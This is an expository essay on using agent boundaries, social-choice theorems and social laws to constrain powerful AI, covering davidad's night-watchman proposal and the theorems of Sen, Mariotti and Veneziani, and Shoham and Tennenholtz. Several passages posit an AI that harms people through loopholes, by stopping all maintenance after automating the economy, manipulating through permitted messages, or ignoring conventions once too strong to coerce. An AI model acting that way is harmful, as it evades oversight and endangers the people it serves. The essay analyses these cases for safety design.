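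The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, hopes to use boundaries as a minimum standard of safety for very powerful AI. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that there is a set of human-understandable features of possible futures, each scored at zero or below, such that humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe if every score stays near zero. The hypothesis also holds that keeping the scores there is feasible. Lakin (2024), in *Safety First*, repeats an analogy from an earlier explanation of the plan, in which someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. That explanation also included a warning that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

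Davidad thinks boundary violations could supply most of the features. Engineers would then not need to teach the system much ethics, but the system would also do less for them. It could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the patient's own boundary.

In 2022 davidad sketched a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that guarantees its citizens a basic level of security and does nothing more. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, quotes his description of its utility function. On the plainest reading, it is

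U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ),

where bᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen i's boundaries and negative if somebody does, and rᵢ is zero unless citizen i falls short of a baseline level of natural resources. The guardian's score is that of whichever citizen is worst off.

This makes protection a goal rather than a side constraint. In the earlier example, five agents are each about to wipe a different user's directory. Suppose the guardian can stop them only by wiping a sixth user's. If each loss counts as −1, the worst-off user is at −1 either way, so the guardian has no preference between one loss and five. And once some citizen has suffered a violation of −5 that the guardian cannot undo, it has no reason to prevent violations of −4 against everyone else. Designers could tell it to break ties by looking at the next-worst-off citizen, but then it would wipe the sixth directory. Lakin otherwise supports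 the use of boundaries but disagreed with asking an AI to minimise violations.

Davidad wrote in early 2024 that boundaries are not enough, and that a safety agenda based on them would also have to specify a few constructive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. He agreed with a similar statement about clean air and water in his dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). The resource term in the guardian's utility serves the same purpose.

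The guardian would also hold enormous power. Davidad wrote that once the guardian was in place, everyone could have their own AI, because the guardian would stop them from going to war, but that a single failure would be fatal. D'Alessandro advised supporters of boundaries to study Nozick's tradition and the republican literature on non-domination rather than reinvent them. A republican would object even to a guardian that never failed, because its citizens would be in the same position as a slave with a kind master.

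### Harm that crosses no boundary

A reader of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) asked what would count as piercing a boundary and listed seven cases. Davidad answered with a definition. We have a simplified model of how a person normally perceives and acts, in which influence passes only through the usual channels. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse, compared with the best model that has the same parts but lets influence pass between any of them. These are five of his verdicts:

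| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals have to cover food |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk out to the street |
| Offering a bad trade to someone whom an advert has just primed to accept it | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that nobody has corrupted |
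| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works like ordinary human influence |

The baseline is what people can typically do. Davidad adds that putting more concrete around someone who is already effectively imprisoned would make no further difference, because the model's prediction has already failed. Food is the most damaging case for the idea, since an agent could starve a city without touching anyone. Lakin answers that boundaries might include property, which would protect the food, but someone else points out that most people's food belongs to a farmer.

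Withdrawing support can cause the same problem more slowly. A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops all maintenance. Everyone dies, yet the AI never crossed their boundaries. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But if people had come to depend on the AI without a promise, it would cross no boundary by stopping, just as B crosses none when it stops clearing A's temporary files after a year. The guardian's resource floor, rather than the boundary, protects people in this case.

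The surgeon presents the opposite difficulty, because we want the boundary to be crossed. Lakin sees no conflict if the patient has consented, although he thinks consent does not excuse every crossing. Davidad agrees about the surgeon but sees a gap in the current mathematics, under which an overzealous protector would stop the scalpel even if the patient had consented. He thinks "boundary protocols", rules for when an agent may open its boundary, would be strictly better than his present version, but he does not know how to formalise them. Critch's story about Alex and Bailey suggests how such a protocol might work for a patient who is awake, but it is less helpful for one who arrives at the hospital unconscious.

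Davidad calls manipulation a weak point of the concept. In the inbox example, B could send A a message that persuades it to delete its own files. Infiltration would be zero, because the message arrived through the permitted channel and A followed its usual rule in acting on it. Davidad thinks some sounds and images would count as piercing because they are so far outside normal experience, but he admits that ordinary advertising is already "pretty bad". He suggests two remedies. The first is to forbid highly capable autonomous systems from communicating with people at all, and to have weaker AIs reject any action that amounts to a message. The second is to test for deception directly, which requires a model of what people believe. The second remedy loses much of the concept's original appeal, since B would again have to know what is going on inside A.

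Other readers doubted that further patches would help. One imagined that Bob, who knows Steve well and wants to hurt him, creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer. Steve never finds out, and nothing crosses his boundary because nothing reaches him. Philosophers dispute whether people can be harmed by things they never learn of, so Bob may not have hurt Steve. Either way, the reader's wider point was that people can close only the loopholes they can think of, and an AI that wanted to hurt Steve could think of more.

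Another reader predicted that any precise definition of a boundary would face a dilemma. If the boundary is narrow, there will be easy ways to destroy the agent without piercing its boundary. If it includes the agent's whole state, everyone will pierce everyone else's boundary all the time, and a theory of implied consent will have to determine which piercings are acceptable. By listing extra goals, Davidad accepts the first half of this dilemma. He tries to avoid the second by relying on typical human interactions, but someone still has to decide what is typical.

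### Whether a blanket picks out an agent

All of this assumes that we can find the boundaries. A Markov blanket is a property of a model, and the same piece of the world can have many models. A rock has a blanket too. Critch's fourth condition should exclude the rock, which makes no decisions to preserve itself, but whether something makes decisions depends partly on how we choose to describe it.

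Boundaries are harder to define for agents that move. Suppose each variable in the model describes a small fixed region of space, and a grasshopper might jump left or right. No fixed set of regions will follow its skin in both cases. A variable such as "the state of the grasshopper's skin, wherever it is" would follow it, and Critch allows such variables because his four parts need not be regions of space. But defining that variable requires already having decided what the grasshopper is.

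Viruses are a hard case for the claim that boundaries can be defined without preferences. A reader of Lakin's post observed that a cell generally lets a virus in through its membrane, as it does nutrients. The reader could see no way to count the virus's entry as a violation, but not the nutrients', without mentioning the cell's preferences. One could say that the virus destroys the cell's decision rule while the nutrients maintain it, as Critch's fourth condition suggests, but this makes survival the standard instead of preferences. That standard may be good enough for a cell, but it is a poor one for a person who has decided to refuse treatment.

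Davidad intends people to help draw up the list of entities that the system protects, rather than relying on an algorithm to discover them, which makes the proposal more practical but less objective. Commenters on the dialogue asked when a baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia violates one, and how much alcohol one person may serve another before it counts as poisoning. Lakin raised the problem that other agents look independent to us only because we cannot see inside them. A person would no longer be sovereign to an observer who had a detailed scan of their brain and could simulate it, and the abstraction would no longer hold. The most capable AIs would be the most likely to have that ability.

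Nobody seems to have published a test of Critch's measure on working AI agents. His formulas require a complete description of the world, which no one could write down for a human being. Two small programs on one computer would be easier to test, because a researcher can log all their memory and network traffic. As of 2024, Davidad's plan had about £50 million in British government funding over three years, according to Lakin. But Davidad's verdicts on the seven cases are his own judgments, not the output of a program. He also thinks the current mathematics handles time inadequately, because it assumes a single clock for the whole world.

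### Boundaries between agents with different values

People have long drawn boundaries by agreement, without measuring information. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith approaches the subject from this liberal tradition in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy, the standard imaginary example of a dangerous AI, wants only to make paperclips and takes everything apart for material. Carlsmith separates the fear that it will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments from the fear that it will gain enough influence to shape the future by its own values instead of ours.

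Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and fill their own garages and backyards with paperclips. By liberal standards they are doing nothing wrong. Carlsmith calls a desire to stop them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. The boundary therefore protects a sphere of control, and interference is judged against a baseline of who legitimately owns what. That raises old disputes about property and taxation, which he does not try to settle.

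He does not treat boundaries as absolute. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and a genocide may justify crossing a national border. He notes that the reason for crossing one boundary is often to prevent the violation of another inside it. Lakin faced this issue when a commenter asked about killing Hitler in 1940. He wondered whether the theory would need to minimise net violations, and disliked how close that was to utilitarianism.

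Carlsmith would protect some AIs as well as people. If we already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, he sees no good reason to leave them with no influence just because their values differ from ours. He is unusually open to including AIs that are not conscious, though he admits it is hard to say where this would stop.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, rely even less on shared values. They reject the assumption that reasonable agents with enough time and information would end up agreeing on one ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. In their view, people with lasting disagreements live together through conventions, norms and institutions. Traffic laws, for example, let strangers cross a city safely although they have different destinations and have never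 discussed their values. An AI should likewise learn what is appropriate in each setting, let communities adapt its rules, adjust as norms change, and answer to many centres of authority instead of one.

This conflicts with Critch's hope that boundaries already exist and can be found. Leibo and colleagues say that different communities draw them in different places. They mention indigenous communities that try to make outside developers negotiate under traditional systems of land tenure. An AI could not work out whose land it was by counting bits. They also argue that people often can't tell which of their own rules are essential for cooperation and which are "silly", since breaking either kind brings the same punishment. An agent that kept only the rules whose purpose it understood might discard an essential one. They argue for a way to design AI but do not test an agent built that way.

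Conventions may hold only while no party is strong enough to ignore them. Leibo and colleagues say that people keep to rules they dislike because they accept the process as legitimate, because the state can coerce them, because the rules serve the interests of powerful groups, or because the practice is well established. An AI that became much stronger than everyone else would have nothing to fear from coercion and might no longer gain from the rules. Legitimacy and habit would then have to keep it within the rules. Leibo and colleagues treat power-seeking AI as one case of the general danger of concentrated power, which helps explain why they want many centres of authority. Davidad's night watchman instead deals with that danger by concentrating power in one place.

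Carlsmith finds only two things that stop agents from crossing boundaries in the pessimistic picture of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. These are hard power and ethics, and in that picture the AIs have all the hard power and lack ethics. Carlsmith then imagines that his paperclip-lovers become the dominant group through hard work and fair dealing. He stipulates that they continue to respect everyone's boundaries and that the rest of humanity keeps backyards that are enormous by today's standards. Most of the universe still becomes paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but closer to losing a race for empty territory than to being invaded, and so a much weaker justification for violence. The stipulation removes the worry that the paperclip-lovers would abuse their power. In practice, people would have to decide whether to trust them while it was still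 possible to stop them.

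## Theorems on non-interference in collective choice

Davidad's night watchman would rank possible futures by a single score that depends on how every citizen fares. Economists call such a ranking a social ordering. They write down axioms, or conditions that a good ordering should meet, and prove which orderings meet them all. Very few do when the axioms include a principle of non-interference.

Write an outcome for two agents as u = (u₁, u₂), where u₁ is agent 1's welfare and u₂ is agent 2's. A social ordering ranks every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed, and it is transitive: if u is at least as good as v, and v at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. The sign u ≻ v means that society ranks u strictly above v. Three more terms are needed:

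- Weak Pareto, a form of unanimity: if every agent is better off in u than in v, then u ≻ v.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, so (10, 4) and (4, 10) tie.
- Dictatorship: there is one agent such that u ≻ v whenever that agent is better off in u, however badly the others do.

### The principle and an example

Mariotti and Veneziani (2017), in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, take from Mill the idea that society should not penalise people after changes in their situation that do not affect others. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, give the formal version for two agents. Suppose that u ≻ v, for whatever reason. Agent 1's welfare then changes by ε_u in the first outcome and ε_v in the second, while agent 2's stays the same:

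u′ = (u₁ + ε_u, u₂) and v′ = (v₁ + ε_v, v₂), with ε_u ε_v > 0.

The last condition means that agent 1 either gains in both outcomes or loses in both; otherwise the principle does not apply. If agent 1 is still better off in u′ than in v′, Non-Interference requires that society does not now rank v′ ≻ u′, though it may rank them equally. The same holds for agent 2.

On the shared disk, suppose the administrator's scheduling program decides what B does by ranking the outcomes for both users. Listing the welfare of A's user (agent 1) first and B's user (agent 2) second, the outcome is u = (10, 4) if B waits and v = (1, 12) if B deletes A's files. A scheduler that adds up welfare gets 14 for waiting and 13 for deleting, so B waits. Then A's user loses the client she was doing the work for, and her files are worth much less to her. The outcomes become u′ = (2, 4) and v′ = (0.5, 12), with totals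 of 6 and 12.5, so B deletes the files. A's user still prefers to keep them, and her loss leaves B's user's welfare unchanged in both outcomes, yet it reverses the ranking against her. The sum therefore violates Non-Interference.

A scheduler that looks only at the worst-off user does not switch. The lowest welfare level is 4 in u and 1 in v, then 2 in u′ and 0.5 in v′, so the scheduler ranks waiting first both times.

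A defender of the sum would say it was right to switch. A's user stood to lose 9 from the deletion before she lost her client and only 1.5 afterwards, while B's user stood to gain 8 in both cases. If losing the client had hurt her equally with or without the deletion, the difference between the totals would have stayed the same, and so would the ranking. Her loss affects the sum's ranking only by changing how much she has at stake, and many people think a fair scheduler should take that into account. Non-Interference instead lets her veto the reversal as long as she has any stake left.

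### Why the full principle leads to a dictator

The full principle covers gains as well as losses, which makes it much more demanding. In *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2013) proved that, for a finite group, any social ordering satisfying both Non-Interference and weak Pareto is dictatorial.

Two agents are enough to show how this happens. Call it a win for an agent when the two disagree about a pair of outcomes and society sides with that agent. Suppose each wins once:

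- (10, 4) ≻ (1, 12), a win for agent 1
- (4, 3) ≻ (12, 1), a win for agent 2

Both verdicts are reasonable, and both favour whoever would otherwise be worst off. Now apply Non-Interference to the first. Raise agent 1's welfare from 10 to 11 and from 1 to 4. Agent 1 still prefers the first outcome, so (11, 4) must be at least as good as (4, 12). Both agents are better off in (12, 5) than in (11, 4), so by weak Pareto

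(12, 5) ≻ (4, 12).

The principle also applies to the second verdict if agent 2's welfare rises from 3 to 12 in the first outcome and from 1 to 5 in the second. Agent 2 still prefers the first outcome, so (4, 12) must be at least as good as (12, 5), which contradicts the line above.

Other numbers give the same contradiction. If an agent's two welfare levels would have to move in opposite directions, we can raise both and then lower both, with a small improvement for everyone between the two steps to keep the ranking strict. So at most one agent ever wins a disagreement. Disagreements can't all be ties, because (5, 5) and (6, 6) would then both tie with (4, 7), and so with each other, although everyone prefers (6, 6). So one agent, say agent 1, wins at least once, and agent 2 never does. Agent 1 then wins every time, because if some disagreement were a tie, we could make both agents slightly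 worse off in agent 1's preferred outcome and agent 2 would win, which is impossible.

The table shows how some simple rankings avoid the contradiction, each by giving something up.

| Society ranks outcomes by | Weak Pareto | Anonymity | Non-Interference for losses | Non-Interference for gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The worst-off agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
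| The best-off agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| How many agents reach a decent standard of living | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 1's welfare alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The fourth ranking is fair and non-interfering, but it ignores any improvement that doesn't move somebody above the line, even one that everybody wants. Ranking outcomes by total welfare can satisfy the principle if it covers only changes of equal size in the two outcomes. Ranking them by the product of the welfare levels satisfies a version that covers changes in equal proportion.

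The theorem also depends on the number of agents being finite. Alcantud's *Liberal approaches to ranking infinite utility streams* constructs an ordering for an endless series of generations that satisfies weak Pareto and both halves of the principle without a dictator. It first compares the welfare floor that each series approaches in the long run, and compares the first generation's welfare only if those floors are equal. A single generation's gain or loss can't change a long-run floor, so it can't affect the first comparison. But if two series differ only for the first thousand years, their long-run floors are the same and the first generation alone determines the ranking. Because the construction requires infinitely many generations, it is little help in a finite case such as a disk with six users.

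### Protection against losses leads to equality

One natural way to weaken the principle is to keep the veto for losses and drop it for gains. Lombardi and colleagues call this the Weak Harm Principle. They argue that it keeps the most intuitive part of the idea, which is that society should not switch its preference against someone who has just suffered a loss that affected nobody else.

Ranking outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off agent satisfies the principle. Suppose the lowest welfare level is higher in u than in v, and agent 1 then loses welfare in both, which gives u′ and v′, but she still prefers u′. If she is the worst-off agent in u′, she is even worse off in v′, so the lowest level in v′ is below the lowest level in u′. If she isn't, the lowest level in u′ is at least as high as in u, and the lowest level in v′ is no higher than in v, so u′ still ranks above v′.

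Surprisingly few other orderings satisfy non-interference once we add weak Pareto and anonymity. Suppose society ranks the unequal outcome (12, 1) above the more equal (5, 6). Agent 1 then suffers a loss in both outcomes, from 12 to 5 in the first and from 5 to 2 in the second. She still prefers the first, so society may not reverse its ranking against her, and (5, 1) must be at least as good as (2, 6). By anonymity, (2, 6) ties with (6, 2). But both agents are better off in (6, 2) than in (5, 1), which contradicts weak Pareto. Society therefore cannot rank (12, 1) above (5, 6). The same argument works if agent 1 starts with a million instead of 12, so no gain to her, however large, can make up for leaving agent 2 at 1.

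Mariotti and Veneziani (2009) proved the first result of this kind in *‘Non-interference’ implies equality*. They used a stronger harm principle, under which society must keep siding with the agent who suffered the loss and may not move even to a tie. The resulting ordering is leximin, which compares the worst-off agents, then the next-worst-off if those are equal, and so on. Lombardi and colleagues obtain leximin from the weaker principle together with anonymity and strong Pareto, which counts an outcome as better if it benefits somebody and harms nobody.

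Leximin is very sensitive to small errors. It ranks (0.001, 0.5) above (0, 1), but (0, 0.5) below (0, 1), so an error of a thousandth in estimating one agent's welfare can reverse the ranking. Lombardi and colleagues therefore also consider orderings that vary continuously with welfare, which rules out leximin. If they also relax strong Pareto to weak Pareto, the only ordering left is maximin, which compares only the worst-off agents and ranks outcomes equally when those agents are equally well off. The night watchman's score has this form, so it doesn't distinguish one loss from five. The tie-breaking rule that would distinguish them would turn the score into leximin, with the same sensitivity to error.

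Critics pointed out that the 2009 result was less surprising than it looked. François Maniquet had shown that the stronger harm principle, together with anonymity, already implies Hammond Equity, an explicitly egalitarian axiom. When two agents' interests conflict and everyone else is unaffected, that axiom forbids society to prefer the outcome with the wider gap between them. In the 2013 working-paper version, Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani respond with a counterexample. They set zero as a decent standard of living and rank outcomes by how many people reach it. This ranking satisfies anonymity and the Weak Harm Principle, but it puts (2, −5) above (−1, −1) because one person reaches the standard in the first outcome and nobody does in the second. The weaker principle therefore does not imply Hammond Equity, even when combined with anonymity.

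But the principle doesn't produce equality on its own. A ranking that follows agent 1's preferences, and agent 2's whenever agent 1 is indifferent, satisfies the Weak Harm Principle and strong Pareto but is about as unequal as a ranking can be. Lombardi and colleagues accept that much of the egalitarian result comes from anonymity. The result also reverses if society protects people after gains instead of after losses. Lombardi and Veneziani showed that the benefit half of the principle leads to leximax, which puts the best-off agent first. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for equality, unless there is an independent reason to protect people after losses and not after gains. One such reason is that an unlucky person should not also be penalised, but someone who accepts this already has some sympathy for the badly off.

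Anonymity also requires welfare levels to be comparable between agents, which is a strong assumption even for people. If agents 1 and 2 are AI systems whose designers chose their reward scales separately, a reward of 10 for one may not be comparable to a reward of 10 for the other, in which case swapping them makes no sense.

### Sen's paradox

The best-known conflict between liberty and unanimity comes from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen imagined two men, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it. Sen's condition for liberty requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at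 least one pair of outcomes that is their own business.

| Comparison | Who settles it | Society's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The prude reads it, or nobody does | The prude | Nobody above the prude |
| The lewd man reads it, or nobody does | The lewd man | The lewd man above nobody |
| The prude reads it, or the lewd man does | Both agree | The prude above the lewd man |

The three verdicts form a cycle, so no outcome is best. Sen concluded that a society cannot guarantee even this much liberty and also respect every unanimous preference.

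Both men have what Carlsmith calls meddling preferences, since each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. One response is to ignore such preferences when checking for unanimity, though someone then has to decide which preferences are meddling. Mariotti and Veneziani's result does not depend on meddling. Their agents are simply better or worse off, and the principle applies only when a change affects a single agent.

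### Rights as permitted moves

Another response is that Sen misdescribed rights. In his model, having a right means that society's ranking of outcomes must follow your preference. In the 1980s, Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others proposed describing rights with a game form instead. A game form lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not anyone's preferences. In this account, having a right means being free to choose among certain moves.

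Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura supported this view in 1992 with an example about shirts. Suppose two friends each choose a white or a blue shirt for a party without knowing what the other will wear. The first wants to match and the second wants to differ. If the first guesses wrong, he would have preferred the outcome of wearing the other shirt. In Sen's terms, society has failed to follow his preference in a matter that is his own business, even though he wore the shirt he chose and nobody interfered with him.

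File permissions are a game form. If A's user may keep or delete the files in her directory and B has no command that deletes them, she has her right over those files however the scheduler ranks the outcomes.

The game form removes Sen's circle because society no longer ranks anything, but it doesn't restore unanimity. If each man has his own copy of the novel and decides for himself whether to read it, the prude won't and the lewd man will, yet both would prefer the reverse. They could agree that the prude will read if the lewd man abstains. But each would gain by breaking the agreement, and Sen worried that enforcing it would mean policing what people read at home. He later argued in *Minimal Liberty* (1992) that the conflict with unanimity survives when we describe rights as game forms. He was right, but the conflict is less troubling in this form. It means that people who use their rights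 may end up with an outcome that none of them likes best, which is also true of most markets and families.

### Whether everyone's rights can hold together

A game form needs an outcome for every combination of moves, which raises the question of whether people can all exercise their rights at once. Philosophers call rights compossible if everyone can exercise them together. In *The Construction of Rights*, Dowding and van Hees (2003) compare the social-choice and game-form accounts with a third by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. They argue that rights are not compossible in any interesting sense, and that insisting on compossibility leaves people with no rights or vanishingly small ones. They prefer to drop the requirement and derive rights from more basic moral values, which means that rights cannot be the whole of morality.

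Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees made a related argument against libertarians who want to rely on rights alone. In *The Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism* (2014), they proved that no system of rights can satisfy completeness, conclusiveness, non-imposition and symmetry together. In the ordinary sense of these words, rights are complete if they settle every case, conclusive if nothing overrides them, and symmetric if everyone has the same rights. Non-imposition suggests that the system does not force a result on people from outside.

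The free 40 GB on the disk illustrates the tension, though it is not a proof. Suppose A and B both want all of it. If the rights are symmetric, either both may take it or neither may. If both may, they can't both succeed, so either one agent's right is overridden or the rights don't settle the dispute. If neither may, the administrator has imposed an outcome that both users dislike. A first-come, first-served rule is the same for everyone, but it settles the case by an accident of timing and needs a further rule for two requests that arrive together.

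Kogelmann and Stich (2015), in *The Irrelevance of the Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism*, reply that the proof matters only if libertarians are committed to all four conditions, and that some of the most prominent libertarians reject completeness and conclusiveness. This is a good defence of those libertarians, but it does not refute the proof. A designer who wants to govern a group of agents by rights alone would still have to choose which condition to give up, and without completeness, some disputes would have to be decided another way.

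### Orderings and constraints

Mariotti and Veneziani's theorem and Sen's paradox both concern a ranking of outcomes for a whole group. They apply when a designer gives one system, or a team of agents, an objective computed from how all the users fare. A scheduler with such an objective will sometimes switch to an outcome that is worse for a user after a change that affected only that user, unless it always follows one user's interests or sometimes passes over an improvement that everyone wants.

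The theorem doesn't apply to a side constraint such as "do not delete A's files without permission", because the constraint doesn't rank outcomes. Such a constraint also protects A's user more firmly than Non-Interference would. Non-Interference takes society's earlier ranking as its baseline, rather than the earlier state of her files, and protects her only against a reversal of that ranking. She would therefore have no complaint under Non-Interference if the scheduler had ranked deletion above keeping the files from the start.

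But if B chooses among the permitted actions by adding up the users' welfare, its choice is open to the same objection as the scheduler's.

Dowding and van Hees's argument is closer to constraints, because it concerns what agents may do. Here it matters whether a right prohibits others from acting or entitles its holder to a result. Six agents can all obey a ban on deleting each other's files, for example by doing nothing, but if each is entitled to 60 GB, a disk smaller than 360 GB can't satisfy them all.

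## Social laws: restrictions that let each agent plan alone

The designer of a shared system usually wants restrictions that stop agents from spoiling each other's plans but leave each agent enough freedom to reach its goals. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz called such restrictions social laws. They introduced the idea in a 1992 conference paper and developed a fuller theory of it in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

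They had in mind a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in a Stanford building, with members of the department each programming their own. A single programmer could in principle have written the code for every robot, but would have had to foresee all their interactions and start again whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, everyone could have programmed freely and let the robots settle conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or appealing to a central controller, but with many robots they might have had to negotiate at every step. A rule such as "keep to the right of the path" avoids head-on collisions without either approach, and leaves each programmer free to choose the route.

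Formally, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where condition φ holds, and a social law is a set of constraints. T(s, a, L) is the set of states an agent might end up in if it takes action a in state s while everyone obeys law L. For example, a driver who turns left without traffic rules might end up round the corner or in a collision, and good rules remove the second possibility. A stricter law never adds possibilities to T, so agents can predict more, but it leaves them fewer actions to choose from.

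The designer then lists the focal states, which are the states that agents may start from or need to reach. Law L is useful if, for every pair of focal states s and s′,

there is a legal plan such that every execution of the plan from s passes through s′.

A legal plan never takes a forbidden action, and "every execution" covers anything the other law-abiding agents might do. On the shared disk, a law that only forbids deletion is not useful, because A could keep its 60 GB forever and B's job would never run. A law that also made the agents take turns using the space could be useful.

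A useful law protects a set of future options, the focal states, for every agent it binds. It doesn't compare an agent's position with any baseline. Every goal must stay reachable, but reaching it may take far longer than it would if the agent were alone.

### Two traffic laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz's main example is a grid of n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse, with m robots on it. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is. Robots collide if they are at the same point at the same time. A move normally takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is more than 1. Robots receive new destinations at random times.

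Their first traffic law dictates every move. The robots work down the grid, moving left along one row and right along the next, and then return to the top by the rightmost column, which the rows leave free. This loop passes through every point once. All the robots move around it one step at a time, so the gaps between them never change and they cannot collide. A robot needs to know its own position but doesn't have to sense the others. On an n by n grid, it reaches any destination in O(n²) steps, meaning the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n². On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose destination is one step behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

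The second law is much faster, but each robot must be able to sense others one point away, including diagonally. It lays a coarse grid over the original one, dividing it into blocks of 2m by 2m points, and treats the lines of the coarse grid as main roads:

- Odd rows of the coarse grid run right and even rows run left. Odd columns run down and even columns run up.
- At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
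- A robot may turn between rows and columns only k times, where k is a small number, before it enters the block that contains its destination.
- Inside the block, it drives along the lowest row and waits for 2n + ckm time units when it reaches the end or finds another robot in front of it. It then crosses to the opposite corner in exactly 4m − 2 steps, passing through its destination on the way, and leaves by a fixed path.
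- Otherwise it may stop only if the robot in front has stopped.

The proof depends on the rule for the inside of a block. The long wait gives other robots time to reach their destinations. Every robot crosses the block in the same number of steps, so one that set off earlier is always closer to the far corner, and two robots can never be at the same point.

Suppose a robot alone on the grid could make a trip in t steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that under the second law it can make the trip without collisions in t + 2n + o(n) time units, where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. If the trip is long compared with the number of robots, it uses t + o(t) units of energy. Both results assume that m grows no faster than the square root of n. With 10 robots on the 100 by 100 grid, a trip of 100 steps would take about 300 time units, ignoring the smaller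 terms. Almost all the delay is waiting, during which the robot can switch off its engine. If c is only 1.5, the designer can drop the long wait, and the trip takes about 150 time units. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that accelerate efficiently may be worth more than a sophisticated communication system.

The first law is slow because it gives the robots no choice of route, not because they lack sensing. Another law also needs no sensing, yet it guarantees that a robot can reach any destination within 4n time units, or 400 on this grid. All the robots start on the bottom row and drive to a departure point near its right-hand end. From there, each takes any route to the top left corner that moves only left or up, then returns along the top and right-hand edges. Every left or up move takes a robot one step further from the departure point, so robots that left it at different times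 are never the same distance from it and cannot meet. The drawback of this law is that a robot with several destinations may need a separate lap for each.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They also proved that finding a useful law from a description of the agents and the focal states is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case.

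Their proof turns a well-known puzzle of this kind into a search for a law. The puzzle asks whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not-z", is satisfied. The proof gives each clause a state and each variable a pair of actions, such as x and not-x. In the state for "x or y or not-z", action x takes the agent to the next clause's state only if the law forbids action not-x. One further action returns the agent to the first state from anywhere, and the focal states are the first and the last. To make the last state reachable, the law has to forbid one action from each pair and still leave every clause an action that works. Finding such a law is the same as finding values that satisfy all the clauses. Thirty variables allow about a billion combinations of values, and each further variable doubles the number.

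The problem becomes tractable under fairly strict conditions. Let N be the number of states an agent can be in. If each state has at most about log N transitions that lead out of it, a computer can find a law in polynomial time, provided that three more conditions hold:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed limit.
- Between any two focal states there is a plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
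- These plans take no more than about log N / log log N steps.

If the designer drops any of the three, the problem is NP-complete again. Modularity can also make the search polynomial. A robot's state can consist of separate components, such as its location, its orientation and the position of its arm. The search takes polynomial time if there are only about log N components and only a few laws affect each one.

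The hardness result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer needs to find a law only once, before the agents start work, and can often think of a good one, such as "keep right", without any search. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) proves that finding a law remains NP-complete even for more expressive laws, whose conditions can refer to what groups of agents are able to bring about. Such a law could, for example, allow B to write to the disk only while A is still able to finish its job.

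### Restricting agents as little as possible

There are usually many useful laws, and some forbid more than they need to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no other useful law permits everything it permits and something more. Their example is a ring of stations around which robots move forwards, move backwards or rest. "Always move forwards" is useful but leaves the robots no choice. If each robot can see two stations in either direction, a much looser law is enough:

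- A robot may not rest if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are both free.

A robot can then always move forwards safely. If another robot is directly in front of it, that robot may not rest or reverse, so it must move forwards too. If the nearest robot is two stations ahead, it may rest but not reverse, so the station between them stays free. Any law that relaxed one of these rules would have to restrict forward movement instead, so this law is minimal.

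Agents under a minimal law have more room to adapt when their goals change. But minimality does not determine which agent gets the freedom. Suppose A can keep or clear its 60 GB of files, B can run a big or small job, and the only bad combination is A keeping its files while B runs the big job. One law could require A to clear its files and let B choose, while another could restrict B to small jobs and let A choose. Both laws are useful if either choice satisfies A and either job satisfies B, and both are minimal because relaxing either one would permit the bad combination.

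Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that even deciding whether a single prohibition can be lifted from a useful law while keeping it useful is NP-hard. They give a fast method for the case where each agent's only goal is to follow a fixed plan. The method permits every action that cannot push the other agent off its plan.

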